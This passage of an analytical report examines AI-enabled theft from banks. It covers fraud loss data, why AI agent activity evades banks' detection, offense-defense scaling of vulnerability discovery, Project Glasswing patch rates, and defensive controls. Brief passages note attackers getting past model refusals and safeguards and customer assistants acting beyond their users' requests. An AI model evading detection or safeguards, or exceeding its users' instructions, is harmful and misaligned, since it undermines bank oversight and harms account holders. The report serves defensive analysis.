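The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from victims, mostly in the United States. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts their losses at $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Internet-enabled fraud accounted for 85% of the total. The table lists the largest types of crime and those that most clearly involve breaking into systems.

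| Type of crime | Losses reported in 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.13 billion | $19 million |
| Personal data breach | $1.31 billion | $19 million |
| Data breach at an organisation | $435 million | $4 million |
| Malware, botnets and SIM swaps | $51 million | $2 million |
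| Ransomware | $32 million | None |
| All types, including those not listed | $20.88 billion | $893 million |

The last three types before the total make up what the FBI calls cyber threats. They account for $518 million, or 2.5% of all losses. Even this figure includes SIM swaps, in which a criminal persuades a phone company to move a victim's number to another phone.

The true share of losses from break-ins is probably higher, because the FBI gives each complaint only one type. In business email compromise, criminals get a company to send money to the wrong account, either by hacking a real mailbox or by imitating one. Counting all of these cases and all personal data breaches as break-ins would raise the share to 23%. On either count, deception accounts for most of the reported losses.

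The ransomware figure also greatly understates the harm. It normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims don't report any losses. It also excludes victims who go directly to an FBI field office.

The $893 million in the AI column is the total loss reported in complaints that mention AI, whether or not the criminals used it. Someone who lost money to a fake fund that promised AI-driven trading might therefore count even if the criminals used no AI. The figure can also miss losses that did involve AI, because the FBI points out that many victims of investment scams do not realise AI was involved. Only about $6 million of the total came from the cyber-threat categories, where a hacking agent would be most likely to appear. The FBI did not record this label in 2023 or 2024, so the data cannot yet show a trend.

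British figures divide losses by whether the customer approved the payment. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking industry's trade body, puts total losses in 2025 at £1.28 billion, 4% more than the year before. According to Payment Expert (2026), customers approved £576 million of this after being deceived, up 19%. Unauthorised losses, mainly card fraud, fell 5% to £703 million.

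Unauthorised fraud can happen without anyone hacking a bank. For example, a thief may use a stolen card, or card details that the customer typed into a fake website. It can also be hard to distinguish from authorised fraud. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* reports that deception remains the main cause of fraud on the payment services it monitors, but that newer scams make it unclear when a victim lost control of the account. This may help explain why PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and Banks* differs so much, reporting that unauthorised fraud makes up 71% of incidents and losses. PYMNTS attributes this mainly to stolen logins and account takeovers, and many logins are stolen by tricking people into giving them away.

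The British data also bear on the argument about cashing out. Banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, or about 70p of every pound that criminals tried to take. This is a rough modern counterpart to P in Florêncio and Herley's formula, the chance that a bank stops a fraud after the victim has fallen for it. In a foreword to the report, the fraud-prevention companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62% and that reported mule activity rose by 16%. Attempts grew much faster than losses, as one would expect if cashing out were the bottleneck, but better fraud checks would have the same effect. The foreword also reports a decline in fraud that uses malware or remote access to a customer's device.

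If AI were making smaller victims worth attacking, the average loss should fall. In Britain it fell by about 6%, because the number of cases rose faster than the money lost. But the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of fraudulent payments there barely changed, so the average fraudulent payment became much larger. We can't infer much about hacking agents from either result, because most of the money in both countries was probably lost in other ways.

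All these loss figures cover 2025, before any model had completed one of AISI's ranges and before the breaches in South Korea and most of the known thefts in India. Britain has more recent data. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reports a record 220,000 filings to a national fraud database in the first half of the year. But this figure doesn't include the amounts lost, and it too stops before the autumn.

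National totals are also too large to reveal a new crime while it is still small. If agents had stolen $200 million from Americans in 2025, that would have been less than 1% of the losses reported to the FBI. The six Indian thefts, at $5.2 million, would have been about 0.02% of those losses.

### North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts

The largest known theft of 2025, a break-in at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, does not seem to be in the FBI's complaint figures. North Korean hackers took about $1.46 billion, nearly three times the total for all the FBI's cyber-threat categories. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea, but its annual totals include only losses reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Complaint figures can therefore greatly understate losses from break-ins, since a single foreign company can lose more than thousands of American victims combined.

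CrowdStrike puts North Korea's total for 2025 at a "reported" $2.02 billion, 51% more than in 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $1.34 billion. The 2025 total was a record, but without one theft, from Bybit, it would have been about $560 million, less than half the 2024 total.

CrowdStrike describes AI as a way for North Korean groups to deceive people. One group used AI-generated identities to get jobs at exchanges, financial technology companies and banks, and doubled its activity. Another created fake recruiters and fake video meetings to approach employees. CrowdStrike blames a different group for the $1.46 billion theft, which it attributes to tampered software that reached the victim through a supplier, and it does not claim that AI played any part.

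TrendAI also reports that North Korea stole $2.02 billion, but says the operators used remote-access malware. The two companies' descriptions of the method differ too much for either to be used to infer how much of the work AI did. North Korea was stealing large amounts of cryptocurrency before hacking agents became capable, so its success does not depend on them.

### Why AI use is hard to detect

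A bank's systems record logins, requests, times, internet addresses and some details of the device. An agent using an ordinary web browser sends the same kinds of requests as a person would. Inside a network, it can run the same commands as a human intruder. The language model usually runs somewhere else, so the victim sees the commands but not the reasoning that produced them.

As in the Korean and Indian cases, speed alone does not distinguish an agent from an ordinary script, and a criminal can slow an agent down. A change of approach after a failure is a better clue, but a script with many built-in alternatives can also look adaptive, and an agent may write a script and let it do the rest. A skilled person using prepared tools may just as easily be mistaken for an agent.

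Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) explains that banks built their fraud controls assuming that a person is behind every session. Some products track how someone uses a customer's account as well as what they do, so they can detect unusual behaviour even when the password is correct. But unusual behaviour doesn't prove that an AI is using the account, since a customer's relative or a human thief would also behave differently from the customer.

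Software sometimes contains better clues. CrowdStrike found two ransomware programs with the same encryption mistakes, which matched code templates produced by an AI model without safeguards. These shared mistakes are good evidence that a model wrote some of the code, but not that an agent chose the victim or carried out the attack. The strongest evidence still comes from the attacker's own files or an AI company's records, as in the Korean case and Anthropic's investigations.

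### AI agents in American bank accounts

Mills (2026) reported in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Axios, 22 October) that major American banks had found unauthorised AI agents operating in customers' accounts. Most of these agents were assistants to which customers had given their login details and permission to use the account, although the headline could suggest a wave of break-ins. The access was unauthorised because most banks require people to log in themselves.

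In less clear cases, according to Mills' unnamed sources, agents had contacted call centres or appeared to do things their users had not asked for. An assistant could do this by misunderstanding its instructions, with no criminal involved. Mills describes no confirmed case of a thief's agent entering an account, and reports no stolen money. A spokesperson for Morgan Stanley said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

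Some of the agents may still have belonged to criminals. One bank executive told Mills that it was hard to tell agents apart, or to know whether a customer had authorised one. The reports are therefore good evidence that customers use agents and that banks have trouble identifying them, but not that criminals were using agents in these accounts.

Customers' AI assistants will also make criminals' agents harder to find. If one agent in 100 worked for a thief, a test that perfectly distinguished agents from people would flag 99 customers' assistants for every thief's agent. A bank would also need to know whom each agent was working for. A correct password does not show this, because thieves steal passwords and customers give them to their assistants.

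Mistakes by AI assistants could also make loss figures harder to interpret. If an assistant sends money to the wrong person, the customer may say they never approved the payment, while the bank may say the customer gave the assistant access. Britain's division between authorised and unauthorised payments was not designed for payments made by AI assistants, and neither category would show that an assistant made the mistake.

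### Data that would measure agent-run theft

To measure agent-run theft, someone would need to know how much money left in each theft, how much the victim or the bank recovered, and how likely it is that an agent did most of the technical work. The estimate would then be:

agent-run losses = Σ pᵢ × (Tᵢ − Rᵢ)

Here Tᵢ is the amount taken in theft i, Rᵢ is the amount recovered, and pᵢ is the probability that the attack was agent-run. The amounts taken in the six Indian thefts are public, but most of the amounts recovered are not, and neither is the evidence needed to estimate the probabilities. The agents' share could therefore be anything from zero to nearly the whole amount.

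Different organisations hold the information. Banks know what they lost and recovered, AI companies may have the attacker's requests, and police may have the attacker's computer. To estimate a total for the whole sector, researchers would also have to choose cases without regard to whether AI was involved, for example by taking a random sample of all thefts reported to a regulator. Cases often reach the news because someone suspected AI was involved.

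None of the organisations behind these figures publishes data that combine all of this. The FBI's figures depend on what victims noticed, UK Finance sorts losses by payment method and whether the payment was authorised, and CrowdStrike's AI count tracks groups of attackers. Anthropic's study of banned accounts recorded what people did with its model but not what they earned. Kellermann told The CyberWire that financial firms should have to report destructive attacks and cases in which intruders use their systems to attack others. Those rules would fill gaps, but regulators would also need to ask firms what evidence of AI use they had and how much money they recovered.

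## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Loss figures cannot yet show whether AI has made financial firms less safe. The best evidence on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is how quickly each side finds vulnerabilities and how quickly defenders fix them. So far, this evidence suggests that attackers gain more, because AI has sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. Some people who expect attackers to gain more in the short term expect defenders to gain more in the long run.

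### The case for defenders

A company that writes its own software has the source code, while an outsider often has to infer how a private system works from its responses. The company can also search for flaws before it releases a program, when criminals can't yet attack it. Once everyone has installed a fix, no criminal can use the flaw, however many had found it.

Defenders can also get the strongest models first. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure important software before criminals had a similar model. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'.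 Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

AI can help stop a theft without fixing any software. At one bank in the project, Mythos Preview helped staff detect and block a $1.5 million fraudulent transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. AI can also speed up the investigation after a break-in, as it did at Hugging Face.

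### The case for attackers

An attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a bank has 500 systems connected to the internet, and each has a 0.5% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. If the chances are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one system has such a flaw. Halving the risk for every system lowers this only to 71%. The bank would have to cut the risk for each system to about 0.02% to get it below 10%. These numbers are invented, and an attacker who gets into one system still has much to do before moving money, but the example shows why a bank can fix many flaws and still be easy to enter.

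An attacker loses little when an attempt fails, but a bank has to keep payments running while it installs updates, and a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. The ESRB cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5 billion or more.

The ESRB lists several other reasons why banks can't move as fast as attackers. Regulators require banks to test and document changes. Banks also wait for suppliers to write patches, and depend on open-source projects that may not have enough people to keep up. Some banks still run old systems whose designers gave little thought to security.

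The ESRB also warns of "unpatchable time windows", in which an attacker studies a new patch to find the flaw it fixes, then exploits that flaw before a bank has finished testing the patch.

### When more effort helps the attacker

These arguments describe advantages that each side has at any level of technology. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when both sides become more capable together. They compare the defender to a country building a wall along its border. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers all of it is much more than twice as useful.

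They apply the same idea to zero-day vulnerabilities. Their model predicts how many of these the attacker will have:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

Here N is the number of vulnerabilities in the software, A and D are the numbers that the attacker and the defender would each expect to find, and E[S] is the expected number that only the attacker finds. As long as neither side has found everything, this is the attacker's total multiplied by the share that the defender missed. For software with 100 flaws and two equally capable sides, the results are:

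| Flaws found by each side | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools give the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, because fewer flaws are known only to the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

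Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that nobody adds new flaws, and that doubling the effort doubles the number of flaws found. They report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, for example because they use similar tools, the defender does better.

In 2019, it was unclear how often attackers would rediscover flaws that defenders had found. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who had argued that this is rare, so fixing the flaws defenders find does little to reduce what attackers have. The best study at the time supported his view but didn't settle the question. In November 2026, Anthropic gave a higher chance of rediscovery as a reason for changing its rules on publishing vulnerabilities.

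In Anthropic's own records, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to about 1,650 in November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, takes the rise as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws as Claude. But Anthropic updates the records in large batches, so the duplicates may have built up over a longer period. If well-meaning researchers keep finding the same flaws as Claude, criminals with similar models probably will too.

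The model treats a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it, which leaves out the important step of fixing it. Suppose both sides find 90 of the 100 flaws, but the defender has fixed only 20. The attacker then has about 72 flaws to use, compared with nine if the defender had fixed everything it found. Finding more flaws helps the defender in the way Garfinkel and Dafoe describe only if fixing keeps up with discovery.

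### A worked example of the exposure window

The exposure window is the time between the first usable exploit and the installation of a patch. For a single flaw:

exposure = time for the defender to find it + time to patch it − time for the attacker to build an exploit

If the result is negative, the patch arrives first and there is no exposure. The table uses invented numbers and counts days from the software's release. Patching includes writing, testing and installing the update.

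| Case | Defender finds flaw | Patch installed | Attacker has exploit | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Day 60 | Day 100 | Day 90 | 10 days |
| Both sides three times as fast, patching unchanged | Day 20 | Day 60 | Day 30 | 30 days |
| Both sides three times as fast, patching four times as fast | Day 20 | Day 30 | Day 30 | None |

In the second case, AI helps both sides equally, and the patch arrives 40 days sooner than before. But exposure triples, from ten days to 30, because the defender's lead over the attacker shrinks from 30 days to ten while patching still takes 40. As discovery gets faster, the lead shrinks towards zero and exposure rises towards a maximum of 40 days.

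For flaws that attackers find first, faster discovery shortens exposure instead. If the attacker has an exploit on day 60, the defender finds the flaw on day 90 and patching takes 40 days, exposure lasts 70 days. If both sides find the flaw three times as fast and patching still takes 40 days, exposure falls to 50 days. Faster discovery therefore lengthens exposure mainly where defenders used to have a useful head start, and the argument that AI helps defenders more relies on that head start.

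Faster discovery may also slow down patching. A team that receives 60 reports a month and can fix only 20 flaws has a backlog of 240 after six months, which would take a year to clear even if no more reports came in. The team can fix the most serious flaws first, but it has to read the reports to identify them.

The usual rules for publishing vulnerabilities suit a slower pace. Researchers have usually given a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for others. According to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), the change applies to flaws reported from 1 January 2027, and Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for some systems that are hard to repair, including critical infrastructure. A shorter deadline pushes software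 makers to work faster, but if a maker misses it, criminals learn about a flaw that has no patch.

### What happened to the flaws Mythos Preview found

Anthropic's reports allow a rough check on whether fixes are keeping up, but they cover different sets of flaws, so the table does not show a trend.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws counted | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| April | Everything Mythos Preview had found | Less than 1% |
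| 22 May | 530 serious flaws reported to open-source projects | 75 (14%) |
| 2 November | 5,087 flaws of any severity reported to open-source projects | 629 (12%) |

The April figure that Crisanto and colleagues cite was bound to be low because Anthropic had only just announced the model's discoveries. In May the company could still say that most of the 90-day deadlines had not passed. By November, unexpired deadlines were a much weaker explanation for a low figure, although many of the reports were recent.

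The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models have found in open-source software since November 2025. The models had reported 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94%, as real. Only about 13% of the 37,966 had been sent to the software's maintainers, most of them without outside review. Checking the findings therefore held up the process even more than patching did.

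Maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers. In the spring, some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. The maintainers were also receiving many poor reports that other people had produced with AI.

Outsiders have questioned the project's results. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost nothing had been patched and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public records, 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since then. VulnCheck compares the 217 with all 37,966 findings, which is unfair to the maintainers because they cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about. But even by Anthropic's higher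 count, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch.

The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic now offers a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 25 of the service's reports, they rejected 19 and rated the other six as low severity. The service may be less accurate without a person checking its results first. Curl may also have few serious flaws left, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would predict for software that defenders have searched thoroughly.

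Companies seem to fix their own code faster. Customers of Anthropic's commercial scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to companies not having to go through outside volunteers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners in the Glasswing project found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and doesn't show how many flaws they fixed.

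Criminals have made little visible use of these discoveries. VulnCheck linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. This is some evidence against the fear that every patch quickly leads to an attack. But the finding covers only detected attacks on published flaws, and thousands of flaws remain private.

### Patching before Mythos Preview

Organisations were already struggling to install patches before AI began finding flaws in bulk. Crisanto and colleagues cite Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of cases, making this the most common way in for the first time. Stolen or misused logins, previously the most common, accounted for 13%.

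Verizon also found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the American government's cybersecurity agency considers critical, down from 38% the year before. The problem was getting the fixes onto every affected machine. Better discovery would not have helped, because someone had already found these flaws and warned about them.

These figures support the case that AI helps attackers more, but they mostly predate the strongest hacking models, so they do not show that AI caused the decline in patching or the rise of exploits as a way in. Patching also has limits, since 69% of breaches began with something other than an exploit. A bank with perfectly updated software could still lose money if a thief used a stolen login or an employee approved a false payment.

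### How long the defenders' head start lasts

Early access to strong models helps defenders only until criminals have models that are as good. A developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model, but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Defenders can therefore expect their head start to last, at most, roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates this lag at four to seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had been six to ten months. AISI based the new estimate mainly on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026:

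- On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.
- On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI considers the comparison on simulated networks weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But the estimate compares GLM-5.2 with models that predate the jump in ability seen with Mythos Preview, and AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match that jump as quickly.

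The low cost of attacks adds to the pressure on defenders. AISI calculated that an attempt on The Last Ones using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. The DeepSeek figure is far below the $50 to $100 that the BIS economists gave for a full attack with DeepSeek. But it covers one attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the network than the more expensive models.

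The only newer result is the British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from mid-July. According to Aspen Digital, it placed Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 but well below the strongest closed models. That shows open-weight models were still improving, but a ranking doesn't show how many months they were behind closed models.

If the same lag holds for Mythos Preview, the head start ended between August and November. By 2 November, open-source maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws that Claude models had found. On these figures, most of the known flaws would still have been unpatched when criminals could first run a comparable model without safeguards.

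The real head start may be even shorter, because this estimate assumes that criminals cannot use the closed models, and some have done so through stolen accounts. Many defenders have no early access and so get no head start. The head start could last longer if open-weight developers fail to match the jump of spring 2026 or decide not to release their strongest models.

### The short run and the long run

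Many disagreements about AI and hacking are partly about which period people have in mind. The ESRB expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the "short to medium-term" and defenders to gain more after that. Anthropic similarly describes an interim period when people find flaws quickly but fix them slowly, followed by one when developers catch most flaws before release. Neither says how many years the change will take.

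Other sources are more cautious about the short run. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the immediate effect of automated discovery ambiguous. Crisanto and colleagues think the effect depends on how widely the strongest models spread, how well safeguards work and whether defenders can patch flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. They also point out that ordinary measures such as installing patches and changing passwords could have fixed many of the weaknesses used in the Mexican breach. Part of the attackers' advantage therefore comes from defenders not doing this work.

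The evidence for the short-run claim is fairly good. Patching was slow before Mythos Preview and remained slow for open-source software afterwards, and open-weight models are only months behind. But evidence that this has led to more stolen money is missing, since most of the known financial cases involved older kinds of weakness.

The claim that AI will help defenders more in the long run is based mostly on argument rather than evidence. The ESRB says that earlier changes in technology ended up helping defenders, but gives no examples. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells the models that defenders would use. Garfinkel and Dafoe give a more exact condition, which is that defenders would have to find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appear.

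AI could make that condition harder to meet, because people also use it to write software. The Hacker News cites research by the security company Veracode in which roughly 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a security risk, and notes that patches written by AI can also add flaws. If AI doubled the share of flaws that defenders remove each year but tripled the number of new ones, the total would eventually settle 50% higher. If models learn to write safer code, the same calculation would favour defenders.

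### A large bank, a small lender and a smart contract

A large bank is well placed to benefit from better tools in the long run, because it has its own security staff, access to the source code of much of its software, and enough money to run AI searches for flaws continuously. But it is also likely to have old systems, many suppliers and strict rules about changes, which slow patching. In the short run, attackers therefore probably gain most in the outer systems they can reach from the internet, where the Korean breaches happened. The bank's other defences matter more for preventing theft. It can separate its payment systems from the rest of its network and hold unusual transfers for checking, neither of which depends on finding every flaw first.

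A small lender is worse off. It typically buys its software, so it cannot search the code or write its own patches. The ESRB notes that some security costs, such as specialist tools and staff, are much the same for firms of any size, so they burden small firms more. Some of the Indian firms in CERT-In's warnings suffered a second break-in because their repairs were incomplete. But if a small lender's supplier runs the software centrally, a single fix can protect all the supplier's customers within hours, although a single flaw can also expose them all. Whether AI eventually helps small lenders more than their attackers depends largely on the lenders' suppliers.

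With a smart contract, the defender's advantage depends on timing. The owner can search the code for flaws before launch, when there is no money to steal. After launch, thieves can search it too, and they can break even on flaws worth much less than those bounty hunters need. Because the code usually cannot be changed, a flaw may remain exploitable for as long as the contract holds money.

A smart contract that passed a thorough check in 2025 has to withstand attacks using every model released afterwards. Its owner can check it with each new model and, if the model finds a flaw and the contract allows it, move the money out before a thief finds the same flaw. AI may make new contracts much safer but make it riskier to leave money in old ones.

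## What banks, supervisors and AI developers are doing

A criminal using an AI agent to steal from a bank needs a capable model, a way into the bank, a route to the systems that handle money, and a payment that leaves the bank before anyone stops it. AI developers can interfere only with the model, while banks can interfere with the other three. Supervisors mostly push banks to do this faster.

### Access to a capable model

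Anthropic and OpenAI initially took different approaches to keeping hacking ability from criminals. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release and at first gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, such as JPMorgan Chase. In June it extended the project to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Crisanto and colleagues. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone but limited what unknown users could do with it. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, the model refuses fewer requests for defensive work from security staff who have proved their identity. OpenAI also made GPT-5.5-Cyber for organisations that protect critical infrastructure, training it to accept more security work rather than to be much better at it.

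Restricted release excludes every defender the developer has not chosen, probably including most small lenders. Giving access to users who pass identity checks can reach more defenders, but the checks confirm only who owns an account, not who is using it. Anthropic has found criminals using accounts stolen from businesses.

Governments can also interrupt access. On 12 June an American export order led Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The government lifted the order on 1 July, after Anthropic added a new safeguard. Any foreign bank that relied on these models for its defence lost access to them for almost three weeks.

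Refusals and account bans affect people who already have access. In the Mexican campaign, Claude's refusals slowed the attacker but did not prevent the breach. A banned user can try another account or another company's model. Anthropic banned all 832 accounts in its study of misuse, but nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks such bans prevented. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos. This is weak evidence that limits on the strongest models work, because those models were only a few months old.

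The main objection to all these measures is that they do not cover open-weight models or other companies' models, such as the cheap Chinese one that the attacker in South Korea mainly used.

Supporters reply that the limits give defenders more time. Those with early access get a head start with each new closed model, for as long as open-weight models stay some months behind. This helps a bank that can repair its own software within weeks much more than one waiting for volunteers to fix an open-source component.

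### Entry to the bank

Banks' main response to better hacking tools is to patch faster. In Britain, a joint group of financial firms and authorities expects the time for fixing flaws to shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases hours. The Institute of International Finance, which represents large financial firms, argues that banks should also patch outside their usual maintenance periods. Customers and supervisors would then have to accept more planned downtime as a sign of good security rather than failure.

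A bank that receives many urgent patches at once has no safe choice, because installing them untested risks an outage and testing them takes time. The ESRB adds that if the bank fixes only the most serious flaws, an attacker may combine several minor ones into a serious one.

Verizon's figures on exploits support faster patching, but a bank can also reduce the number of urgent patches by disconnecting systems that don't need to be on the internet. Australia's securities regulator has asked firms to do both. However, the Korean attacker got in through outward-facing services for loan brokers and employees, which a bank can't simply switch off.

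### Movement inside the network

A bank can limit what an intruder gains from a break-in by restricting each login to the access its user needs. For example, a login for checking loan applications should not be able to create payments. Banks can also divide their networks into separate parts and have each system check every request, even one from inside the bank. Security specialists call this last approach "zero trust".

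The evidence that these barriers work is mixed. The Korean banks' core systems were not breached, which Hwang Suk-jin of Dongguk University attributes partly to their separation from the internet. In AISI's Zero Energy test, however, two models got through a divided network that no staff were watching.

Barriers work better when staff respond quickly to alarms. In CrowdStrike's data, the average intruder reaches a second machine in 29 minutes, so a bank that needs an hour to approve locking a suspicious account will often act too late. Software could lock the account immediately, but the ESRB warns that an automatic response may also interrupt a legitimate service.

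Banks also need to limit what their own AI agents can do, because an intruder who takes over an agent can use all of its permissions. Crisanto and colleagues recommend that banks keep a list of their agents, log what each agent does, require human approval for high-impact actions and have a reliable way to stop the agents.

### Payment out

Payment controls can catch a false payment whether it results from a stolen password, an AI agent with a new exploit or a dishonest employee, but they have to check the payment against information the attacker could not change. CERT-In asks firms to verify the business records behind a payment and the authority for it, as well as the payment request.

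If someone changes a supplier's bank details in a lender's records, every later payment to that supplier will look correct because it matches the records. An independent check means that a different employee confirms the change by calling the supplier on the phone number in the original contract, not the one in the changed record. Controlling the lender's payment software does not let an agent answer that call.

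Human approval is less useful when one person approves hundreds of payments at once, as happened at Niyogin. A system that flagged payments to first-time recipients, or to recipients whose details had changed, would have given the employee there a shorter list to check.

Limits and delays reduce the damage when such a check fails. If a bank can cancel every payment it is still holding when someone notices the theft, then:

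maximum loss = L × max(0, T − D)

L is the most the system can send to new recipients in an hour, T is the number of hours before someone notices, and D is the delay in hours before a payment leaves. The table uses an invented limit of $20,000 an hour.

| Delay | Theft noticed after | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 hours | $120,000 |
| 4 hours | 6 hours | $40,000 |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | None |
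| 24 hours | 13 days | $5.76 million |

A delay is useful only if someone checks the payments before it ends. The last row uses 13 days because Niyogin discovered its theft 13 days after the final false payment. The limit also has to cover the total sent as well as each payment, since the 523 transfers out of the Indian payments bank averaged only about $315.

Reconciliation catches what the other checks miss. A firm compares the payments that left its account with those it owed according to its own records. If staff at Central Bank of India had compared the two lists on the first evening of the theft and blocked the account, they could have prevented 181 of the 187 transfers. A daily comparison would have been too slow to stop the 94-minute theft at VK Venture.

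Instant payments weaken these controls because the money arrives within seconds. Once thieves have moved it on, as Hindustan Times reports they did through India's IMPS service, the sending bank must ask the receiving bank to freeze it, and the receiving bank may have to ask a third. A bank can still hold a suspicious payment before sending it, but the customer then loses the benefit of instant payment. If a bank sends 100,000 genuine payments a day and its software wrongly holds 1% of them, 1,000 payments a day are late.

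British banks have stopped most attempted unauthorised fraud, which shows that payment checks can work on a large scale. No published study has tested whether these checks would also stop an AI agent, so the evidence that they would is indirect.

### What supervisors have asked for

Financial authorities have mostly told banks to follow existing rules faster and have written few new ones for AI. Crisanto and colleagues reached this conclusion after reviewing responses in ten countries and territories and the European Union. They were giving their own views and not the official position of the BIS, which published their paper. Their examples include:

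- Germany's supervisor, BaFin, set up a division for short "IT spotlight" inspections, which take far less time than a full review.
- The Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks in June to reassess their defences on the assumption that AI lets attackers work at machine speed. It also set up a task force through which banks and authorities share warnings.
- The European Central Bank wrote to banks' chief executives and asked banks to look for even minor vulnerabilities with the AI tools they already had.

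The argument for this approach is that the weaknesses are mostly familiar. International standards already require banks to install patches, control access, check their suppliers and practise recovering from attacks. New rules would take time to write, and AI models might change again before the rules took effect.

But these examples of what supervisors asked for don't show whether banks became safer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found in a review of several firms that the discovery of vulnerabilities was accelerating faster than firms could respond. The ESRB also doubts that banks can cope just by doing the same things faster. Banks currently assess the risk of each vulnerability separately before deciding when to fix it, and many serious flaws at once could overwhelm the people who do this. Even if supervisors are right about what banks should do, they may therefore need to change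 the procedures for doing it.

### Why the ESRB worries about the whole system

The ESRB is more concerned about many banks having trouble at once than about the money stolen from any one bank. It thinks the financial system has coped with cyberattacks because they rarely succeed and seldom overlap. Cheap agents could let criminals attack many firms at the same time. Banks also share cloud services, software and open-source components, so one flaw could expose many of them. Payment and settlement systems are a particular worry because banks cannot easily switch to another if one fails.

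Loss of confidence could then spread the damage to firms that nobody has attacked. In one of the ESRB's hypothetical scenarios, customers move their savings from small banks to large ones after a series of thefts. Rating agencies downgrade the small banks, which have to pay more to borrow. The known thefts are far too small to have this effect, and the public accounts of the Indian cases do not mention customers leaving healthy banks.

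Banks can't deal separately with a danger that comes from shared systems. The ESRB wants AI companies, software makers, open-source maintainers, banks and authorities to coordinate their response across the EU. It suggests that the industry's existing joint security projects could start using frontier models, which would help small banks that can't afford their own specialists. Authorities could also include AI-driven attacks in their stress tests. The United States has started a clearing house called Gold Eagle, which coordinates the discovery and patching of flaws in critical infrastructure, including banks.

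The ESRB also sees a possible use for the EU's AI Act. The law covers foreign developers whose models are on the EU market and places extra duties on those whose models pose systemic risks. It could influence how developers test and release models, but it would not stop criminals from using a model they had already downloaded.

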